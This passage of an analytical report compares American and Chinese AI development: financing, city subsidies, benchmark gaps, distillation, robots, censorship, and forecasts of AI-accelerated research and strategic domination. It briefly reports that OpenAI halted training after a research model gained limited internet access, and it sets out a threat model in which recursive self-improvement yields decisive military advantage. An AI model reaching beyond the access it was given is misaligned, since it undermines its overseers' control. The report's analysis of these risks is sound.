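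Investors seem to judge the spending mainly by revenue. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, missed analysts' forecasts for total revenue and earnings. Its shares fell almost 13% in a day, erasing $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's shares rose after its cloud business grew by 48%, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's results that quarter. Executives who believe in AGI might still talk to shareholders about sales, so the count is weak evidence of their private aims, but it suggests that the companies can raise the money without invoking AGI or China.

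### How public money reaches Chinese developers

China's central government sets priorities and leaves much of the spending to provinces and cities. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how this works:

1. The finance and industry ministries oversee a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8.2 billion. Provinces that want some of the money usually have to add their own.
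2. Local officials who have committed money then need results. Their promotion depends on visible achievements, during their term of office, in industries that Beijing considers strategic.
3. They attract companies with investment funds, free offices and compute vouchers, which typically refund 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing power.
4. Officials elsewhere copy the policies that seem to succeed.

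The second step is the least certain. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. In 2012 the political scientists Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no such link in the party's top ranks, where education and personal connections mattered more. Neither study covers AI. City officials may compete for AI companies partly for the tax revenue.

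The national fund is small by American standards, since Google spends as much in about two weeks. But Chinese companies also pay for computing power. In February 2025 Alibaba alone announced at least 380 billion yuan of spending on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the national fund. The countries therefore differ partly in who adds public money to large private budgets, and for what.

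Beijing plays a more direct part than Washington in deciding where data centres go. In 2022 it launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a network of eight planned computing hubs that lets companies on the crowded coast use data centres in inland provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) explains that officials plan power stations and transmission lines together with the data centres. In the United States, private companies choose the sites and then deal separately with local permits and regional electricity grids.

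Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with plenty of hydroelectric power, has benefited most visibly. One development zone there has more than 26 major data centres, and the local power company built 130 dedicated transmission lines for them. Yet the whole province is expected to have computing power equal to only about 47,000 H100 chips in 2026, roughly a quarter of what American Affairs estimates for one xAI site in Memphis. Good planning has given China electricity and buildings, but it can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

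### What Hangzhou pays for

American Affairs reports that Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and the robot maker Unitree, pays companies 1 million yuan for releasing a model openly and 5 million yuan for uses in manufacturing. If accurate, this would be good evidence for the institutional explanation, because local officials would be paying companies to put AI into factories.

The city's rules of July 2024 are more selective. Up to ten companies a year can each receive between 200,000 and 1 million yuan for open models that attract many downloads, perform well and help other developers. Up to five companies can each receive as much as 5 million yuan for the first use of a large model in a branch of manufacturing. The largest manufacturing award is therefore five times the largest open-model award, but if the city gave every award at its maximum, the totals would be 25 million yuan for manufacturing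 and 10 million for open models.

A year later Hangzhou added much larger grants for general models. The amounts below come from the April 2025 consultation draft of Hangzhou Municipal Government's *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025 年版）* (2025), a plan to make the city an AI industry hub.

| Purpose | Largest award (million yuan) | Awards a year |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model at a leading international level | 50 | No limit stated |
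| Model for a particular industry | 5 | Up to 10 |
| Joint project to apply AI | 5 | Up to 5 |
| Outstanding example of AI in use | 5 | Up to 10 |
| Open-source project | 1 | Up to 10 |

The draft's target for 2025 was two world-class foundation models. If both received the full amount, they would get 100 million yuan in total, compared with at most 125 million for the 25 awards for industry models and applications. Hangzhou kept a maximum of 50 million yuan for core technologies and models in the policy it released that June, according to *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025). Shanghai offers more, with up to 500 million yuan over three to five years for leading scientists who set up new AI research institutions, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

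Local promotion incentives therefore favour AI models as well as factories, since a model near the top of an international ranking is also a visible achievement. Hangzhou's draft also calls 通用人工智能 the "core engine" of new productive forces, though the Chinese term is as ambiguous there as in national plans.

Hangzhou's grant of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) could matter to a small laboratory, since it exceeds the estimated $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run. However, the city pays only for models that have already performed well, so a laboratory still needs someone else to finance the model's development.

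Vouchers can influence a company's choice of chips. The 2024 rules refund up to 30% of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 20% on others. Hangzhou's Shangcheng district has proposed matching the city's refund in full. A company there that rented 10 million yuan of computing power would then pay 4 million if it used Chinese chips and 6 million if it used foreign ones. Chinese chips could cost up to 50% more for the same work and still be cheaper, compared with about 14% more under the city's refund alone.

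But the sums are too small to determine China's pace at the frontier. Hangzhou has budgeted 1 billion yuan for these vouchers over four years, an amount Google spends in about six hours. (American Affairs gives a figure of 10 billion, which seems to be a mistake.) The vouchers probably matter most to small companies, as police contracts mattered to makers of facial-recognition software.

### Duplication in China, concentration in the United States

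Chinese cities offer very similar help. The figures below for Beijing and Shenzhen come from American Affairs, and those for Shanghai and Xiamen come from the cities' own documents.

| City | Largest refund for computing costs | Who gets the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 30–40% | Users of Chinese chips |
| Hangzhou | 20–30%, before any district money | Users of Chinese chips |
| Shanghai | 30%, or 100% for up to a year with district money | New and small companies |
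| Shenzhen | 50–60% | Start-ups |
| Xiamen | 30–50% | Companies with lower revenue |

Even Guizhou, which has specialised in data centres, offers up to 5 million yuan for applications of large models, according to China Daily (2025). That matches Hangzhou's top award for applications. In July 2025 Xi complained that officials everywhere were choosing AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

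Some of this money only moves companies from one city to another. If Xiamen and Hangzhou both raise their subsidies to attract the same start-up, China doesn't gain a start-up. Vouchers can also protect local businesses. Hangzhou's vouchers apply only to approved partners and to computing centres that fit the city's plans, so a company may lose its refund if it rents cheaper capacity elsewhere. The 2025 draft partly addresses this by proposing that Hangzhou build computing centres in the western hubs.

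Officials also have reason to favour results they can count. At a summit Hangzhou held in February 2026, companies signed 12 AI projects worth 25.5 billion yuan (Li, *Hangzhou signs US$3.7b AI GPU deal*). Four months later the city set a target of 5,000 fast-growing start-ups by 2028 (Hangzhou Municipal Government, *Hangzhou launches three-year AI entrepreneurship plan*, 2026). Officials can announce contracts and count companies long before anyone knows whether either has made the economy more productive.

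Duplication can still produce strong industries. CSIS finds that Chinese industrial policy often supports a whole sector, which encourages competition and makes its exports cheaper. But the companies may do less well. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, even as Chinese makers became formidable exporters. Low profits are a bigger problem for AI developers that want to pay for larger training runs. Unpredictable support adds to the problem. About a third of subsidised industries receive help for only one year, and investors charge more for the uncertainty.

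American money is much more concentrated, and the main risk is that expected profits won't arrive. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in an AI laboratory that uses the money to rent the company's servers. The investment then appears as demand for the company's own product. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies have more than $4 trillion of debts and other commitments, some of them off their balance sheets.

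Oracle has $125 billion of debt and shrinking cash reserves, and Mark Malek of Siebert Financial told AFP that a missed payment there "could trigger contagion". Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, although prices then partly recovered.

A crash would slow the American programme even if China's programme advanced faster than ever, so how American finance is organised affects the pace at the frontier independently of any race. The same institutions made the boom possible, whereas no Chinese city could have borrowed enough to build this fast.

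### Who can speed up or stop a programme

Decisions to slow down are the clearest evidence of who controls the pace of AI in the United States. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

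On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted more time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

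The companies announced these as their own decisions. These decisions count against a strict version of the race explanation, in which nobody would give up even a few weeks. Graylin estimates the American lead at only two to three months, so six weeks could have been a large part of it.

The practical setback seems to have been much smaller. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pauses show that companies can stop, but leave open whether they would accept a delay long enough to lose their lead.

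Shareholders would have trouble overruling Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), a trust elects most of its board, and the founders control a share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Financial pressure could still matter in a longer pause. A laboratory that stops training has to keep paying for the computing power it has reserved, unless it can use that capacity to serve customers. Suppliers can also slow a programme unintentionally. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside data-centre capacity was delivered late.

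The US government influences the pace of AI development through export rules, building permits and contracts. It also has stronger powers that it rarely uses on AI. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Chinese officials have more ways to intervene in a company. Developers must register many public generative AI services with the internet regulator, and Hangzhou's city government refunds up to 500,000 yuan of the related testing costs. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. A state-backed investor later bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

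Beijing can use these powers more easily to block something than to make it succeed. Officials could keep H200 chips in Hong Kong, but they couldn't make DeepSeek's training work on Huawei's chips. Yu quotes an official slogan for the arrangement: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Companies usually choose the models they develop, and the 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. Beijing could probably still stop a training run, though it would have more difficulty ordering a laboratory to catch up with OpenAI.

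### Whether rivalry is making the two systems alike

American governments have traditionally avoided owning shares in technology companies, except in emergencies. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already awarded. Much of that money came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed partly to compete with China. A month earlier the Pentagon had agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, because China dominates the supply of these metals.

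The government has also started its own AI project, the Genesis Mission. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. The mission's stated goal is to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI, though the order describes a race for technological dominance and compares the effort's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The department has also offered federal land for data centres, which brings the United States a little closer to China's approach of planning data-centre hubs.

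These measures fit Wang's finding that governments strengthen the state when rivalry seems serious, but they are small compared with private investment. The Intel stake cost about 1.2% of what the four largest corporate spenders planned for 2026. CSIS interprets the stake as a sign that Washington prefers to pick winning firms, whereas Chinese governments more often back a sector and let companies compete within it.

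China has moved towards private companies and markets. Xi met leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma. Ant's listing had been suspended after Ma publicly criticised regulators. A law to protect private business took effect that May, and the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Under Hangzhou's draft, development would be "market-led" and government-guided, companies would get help with stock-market listings, and managers of public funds would be protected from blame when risky investments fail.

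Rivalry explains part of this change. American rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict investment in some Chinese AI companies, which makes other sources of private capital more valuable. Another cause is the property slump, which CSIS notes pushed savings into shares and gave officials a reason to promote technology and manufacturing instead. Officials might therefore have courted private companies even without any contest over AI.

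The two countries now mix public and private money to a more similar degree, but older differences still shape who makes the choices. American Affairs points out that the United States has no national voucher scheme and no dependable way to make states compete to carry out federal priorities. Virginia and many other states do compete for data centres by offering tax breaks, but their governors' careers depend on voters and donors rather than on promotion by a national party.

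A financial crash could show how far rivalry with China has changed the American system. If lenders stopped funding data centres and the government let the weakest companies fail, private finance would still be setting the limits of the programme. If the government instead rescued them, citing competition with China, it would take on risks that American investors have so far carried.

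## What each country builds and how it is used

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese language models trail the best American ones by only a few months, and Chinese factories install far more robots. Kyle Chan argued for Brookings in 2026 that the two countries are making different bets. In his account American companies are racing to AGI, while Chinese companies run three other races:

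- **Efficiency:** they try to get more performance out of scarce chips and memory.
- **Adoption:** they give models away so that developers around the world build on them.
- **Physical integration:** they put AI into cars, phones, glasses and robots.

Chan adds that Chinese companies also rush to build world-class general models, so his claim is about emphasis. The evidence up to late 2026 supports his claim most strongly on physical integration and less strongly on efficiency, and it is mixed on adoption.

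### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Popular accounts often exaggerate how far behind China was at first. The German broadcaster DW, for example, says China was once up to five years behind.

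The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a method from school examinations that calculates a model's chance of success from the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

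How far DeepSeek's V4 appears to lag depends on the choice of tests. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on an unpublished test of converting software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 seemed only about two months behind.

Estimates of how far Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was behind the US frontier varied even more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. On Epoch's broader index, the gap was around five months. K3 was especially weak at research-level mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old American model.

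Kimi K3 also struggled with the hardest security work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the program in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had also compared open-weight models with older closed ones on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports the lag the institute found, but *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute as finding a larger gap outside its narrow tasks.

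Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measures the performance gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the firm's figure for June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a later figure, from after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Chinese gap |
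|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests in five fields | April | About 8 months |
| UK AISI's cyber tasks, open-weight models | July | 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Artificial Analysis index | July | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Epoch's index | July | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October | 3%, compared with 9% in May and 6% in June |

The percentages are the least informative figures, though they look the most dramatic. If two models score 96% and 93%, the questions they still miss may be the ones that matter, and we can't tell from the scores how long the weaker model will take to solve them.

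The gap has also moved in both directions. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the gap on Epoch's index at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, 9 that November and 5 in mid-2026. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 9 points is nearly eight months of progress and 5 points is just over four. The gap may be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and cracks down on distillation.

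This is a difference of degree, and computing power explains it better than institutions do. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Given a shortage that large, it is harder to explain why the gap is so small than why it exists.

### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student learns from good answers without its developers having to rediscover how to produce them. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found a simple example in a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750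 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Laboratories everywhere distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributes over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese companies. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July 2026 that distillation was a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

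Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut the requirement to a third, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would in effect have about a third of that power. The savings are largest for narrow skills. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 84% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but only 34% on difficult science questions, against 72%. Distilled models also need their own trial-and-error training to reason well in unfamiliar settings. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why K3 does so much worse at exploits than at more common tasks.

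Anthropic's own figures are evidence against distillation being the main cause. Anthropic attributes the fewest exchanges to DeepSeek, yet in April 2026 CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. This isn't conclusive, because the counts cover different periods and include only the activity that Anthropic detected. DeepSeek's competitors may also have benefited from its work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports that some people in the industry say DeepSeek supplies a strong open base model and other Chinese laboratories close the rest of the gap with further training.

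Distillation makes China's pace partly dependent on America's. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish homegrown capability, built on Chinese chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. If American laboratories slowed down or kept their best models private, the derived capability would grow more slowly too. A country that relies on it can stay close behind for years without being able to take the lead, and its closeness is poor evidence that its government has organised a race.

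### Efficiency and price

Chinese developers have done serious work on efficiency. Chan describes how DeepSeek's V3.2 reduces computation by applying attention to only selected parts of a long text, and how Alibaba and Moonshot use quantisation, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers. Stored at 16 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 40 H200 chips, while at four bits they would fit on ten.

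Ten data-centre chips is still a lot, but K3's size matters more: it is almost twice as large as DeepSeek V4. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). If so, a Chinese laboratory obtained more computing power and used it to build a much larger general model, as the constraint explanation predicts.

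Price comparisons often match a Chinese model with a stronger American one. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) compares Moonshot's earlier K2.6, at about $1.71 per million tokens (pieces of text), with GPT-5.5, at $11.25. CAISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini across the seven.

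Whether V4 or GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper depends partly on the job. V4 charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, compared with $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a million tokens and writing 100,000 would cost $2.09 on V4 and $1.20 on GPT-5.4 mini. Reading 100,000 and writing a million would cost $3.65 on V4 and $4.58 on GPT-5.4 mini. K3 costs $3 per million tokens, more than some versions of the American flagships. So at equal ability, Chinese models have a modest price advantage, which shrinks as they get larger.

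### Open and closed models

The two countries differ more in how they release models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI finds that the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Osaji reports that Chinese models passed American ones in both monthly and total downloads.

Neither country has a fixed policy, though. OpenAI and Google publish smaller open models, and 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 against premature restrictions on open weights. Meta championed open release in 2024 and then backed away from it, and Alibaba has begun to keep more of its models closed. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, so even K3's openness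 has limits.

Market position explains this pattern better than national character. A company with the best model can charge for access, while a challenger gains users and reputation by giving its model away. Most Chinese laboratories are challengers abroad, and Meta was a challenger too. City grants for open models add a small institutional incentive. If a Chinese company took a clear lead and kept publishing its best model, that would be much stronger evidence of an institutional difference.

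Open release also brings knowledge back to America. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that used Moonshot's Kimi in developing its own model, Inkling. The laboratory could do this lawfully, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models' answers.

### Coding agents and quiet self-improvement

Chan's division fits coding agents least well. American laboratories count on them for recursive self-improvement, but Chinese laboratories are building them too. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding in June 2026. In scaling01's comparison, K3 tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 for first place in writing kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run fast on AI chips. Researchers need fast kernels to test new designs cheaply, so this skill directly speeds up AI research.

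Qian gives two examples of work that looks like self-improvement under another name. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies consider purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute had gone further in September 2025 with what it called a "self-evolving closed loop":

1. AI agents use software tools to carry out real tasks.
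2. The system records what they did.
3. It feeds the records straight back into the model's training.
4. The improved model runs the next round of agents.

The institute's system also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organisation used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement.

People at MiniMax still decide what to build and which results to trust, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the company's research. A hundred new designs may also include none that would improve a frontier model. But these examples are evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories have chosen applications over the frontier. They don't prove a race to AGI either, since any software company gains from automating its own programming. The two countries differ here only in degree, mostly in how much computing power their agents can use.

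### Robots, cars and devices

China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China's manufacturing output is only around 1.7 times America's, so its factories installed roughly five times as many robots for each dollar of output. The size of its industrial base therefore explains only part of the gap. Subsidies, a shrinking workforce and the mix of industries also matter, since electronics and car plants use the most robots. Many of these robots contain little AI and simply repeat the same movements.

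Humanoid robots depend much more on AI. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. The Chinese makers AgiBot and Unitree shipped more than 9,000 of these, while the American companies Tesla and Figure shipped about 150 each. Shipments are a poor measure of useful work. Unitree has sold most of its humanoids for research and education. In one test reported in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, robots succeeded at only 12% of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's summary, *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

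China and the United States are much closer in driverless taxis. Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Google's sister company Waymo gave more than 14 million rides that year, or about 270,000 a week. In ordinary cars, BYD began fitting driver assistance to nearly its whole range in February 2025 at no extra charge. Chan thinks Chinese carmakers are advancing faster than Detroit's, but still counts Waymo and Tesla among the world leaders.

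Consumer devices don't show a general Chinese lead either. In December 2025, ByteDance and ZTE launched a phone whose assistant operates other apps for the owner, before Apple had released anything comparable. WeChat and other major apps soon restricted the assistant's access. Chan also mentions smart glasses from Alibaba, Xiaomi and Huawei, but the best-selling AI glasses are American. Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025.

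China's industrial base is the best single explanation for its strength in physical AI. A company in Shenzhen can buy motors, batteries, cameras and sensors from suppliers that already serve makers of phones, drones and electric cars. Local investors such as Liuzhou's city government then help a prototype reach the factory. Institutions also contributed, because decades of industrial policy helped create those suppliers. But a city that copied Liuzhou's investment without the suppliers would probably get far fewer robots. American companies build the same kinds of product, so the difference is again one of degree, though it is very large for humanoids.

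### Who uses AI more

Chinese models are popular with developers. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and processed about 85 trillion tokens there. But Epoch AI warns that most people who use Claude don't reach it through OpenRouter. The service is also small. ByteDance's models alone processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, and Google had reported about 43 trillion a day that October. By this rough measure, the two companies were nearly level in late 2025.

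The claim that China leads in domestic use is harder to support. Microsoft estimates that a far larger share of working-age people use AI in the United States than in China, but it has little data on the use of Chinese apps. China's official internet survey found 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, more than twice Microsoft's estimate for that year. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in August 2025 that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI.

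The two surveys cover different age groups. If every Chinese user were between 18 and 64, about 55% of Chinese people that age would be users, the same share as in the United States. The true share must be lower, because children and pensioners use chatbots too. The United States was therefore probably ahead in mid-2025, but by less than the gap between the headline figures. By December 2025 the number of Chinese users had grown to 602 million.

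China does better if we allow for income. Its GDP per person is less than a sixth of America's. If the share of people using AI followed the relationship that Anthropic found for Claude, Americans would be nearly four times as likely as Chinese people to use it. The ratio is about 1.5 in the surveys and 1.7 in Microsoft's figures, so AI is spreading faster in China than the country's income would suggest. Free apps from competing companies and official encouragement are both plausible causes, but we can't separate their effects with either survey.

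China reports a higher share of companies using AI than the United States does, but the two figures cover different kinds of firms. China's industry ministry said in January 2026 that more than 30% of manufacturers above a minimum size used AI. A US Census Bureau survey from around the same time put the share of all American businesses at about 18%, but that includes millions of very small firms that the Chinese figure leaves out. Neither figure distinguishes firms that use AI to run a production line from those that only use it to draft emails.

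Use by public bodies is even harder to compare. Shenzhen's Futian district announced 70 AI "digital employees" in February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, and SCSP documents other state uses of DeepSeek and Qwen. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Neither count measures how much people use these tools. On present evidence, China has more ambitious targets for AI use than the United States but no established lead in actual use.

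### Censorship and surveillance

Censorship is the clearest difference in kind. Under a Chinese technical standard issued in 2024, developers of public chatbots must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of those tested. They must also keep a bank of questions that it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The institutional explanation fits best here, because a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to meet such requirements whatever its customers want and however many chips it has.

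The United States has no equivalent of China's rules for public chatbots. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying models with what he considered ideological bias. The order puts pressure on suppliers but doesn't stop them from selling other models to the public. Chinese rules have less effect abroad once a company publishes a model's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

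The two countries differ less in surveillance technology. Police in both use facial recognition, and companies in both export it. In April 2025 US immigration authorities agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for software to track migrants. General models are creating new ways to conduct surveillance. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists state surveillance among the uses that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

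The larger difference is whether residents can stop their police from using facial recognition. Both China and the United States restrict how private companies use it, China through national rules that took effect in June 2025. But in 2019 San Francisco's elected supervisors banned the city's police from using it, and residents of Chinese cities have no way to force such a ban on their own police.

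## Forecasts: would AGI make institutional differences irrelevant?

Nearly all the evidence for the institutional explanation, such as Liuzhou's robots and the debts of American cloud companies, comes from the years before AGI. Institutions could explain those years well and still explain little of what follows. If AI takes over AI research, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage. How each country finances its companies or promotes its officials would then matter much less than which country reached AGI first.

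This objection applies even if neither government wants a race. A country that developed AI for purely commercial reasons could still come to dominate its rival or fall under its rival's control.

### How a short lead could become decisive

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out how this might lead to domination. With the timing filled in, the argument runs:

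1. A laboratory builds AI that can do much of its research, and runs many copies of it.
2. The copies find improvements faster than the human staff did, and each improvement makes the copies better researchers.
3. A rival goes through the same stages some months later, when the leader is already much further on.
4. The leader's AI speeds up its economy and its technology, and improves its officials' decisions.
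5. This superiority becomes military superiority before the rival can catch up.

Suppose the rival is seven months behind, the average Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index, when the leader's research doubles in speed. The rival needs seven months to reach the point where the leader sped up, and by then the leader has made what used to be 14 months of progress. The rival's research then doubles in speed too, so it stays seven months behind, but those seven months now contain twice as much progress. If research keeps accelerating, the gap in capability keeps growing while the gap in time stays the same.

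Turning better AI into military power may take longer, because missiles and drones need factories, and China has more of those. Cyberattacks are a quicker route, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* raises the possibility that superintelligence could use them to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons.

But a lead is decisive only if the leader can use it before the rival acts. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese planners who thought the United States was about to build superintelligence would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, which could mean limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centres and chip factories.

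### Measured speed-ups in AI research

Forecasters have had to revise their expectations of automated research quickly. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the evaluation group METR, suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. By late 2026, METR was measuring how much AI had already accelerated research at a leading laboratory.

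METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it.

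In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

- **Better methods are only one source of progress.** The other is more training compute. If each normally supplies half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
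- **Research needs experiments as well as work.** In a simple model where labour and chips for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without extra chips takes nine times as much labour.
- **Easy ideas run out.** Faster research uses them up sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work.

Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for each calendar day. The company's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. But the required increase in labour depends heavily on the estimate of acceleration. METR's estimate falls to a factor of 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Under the same assumptions about methods and experiments, that would require only a little over three times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

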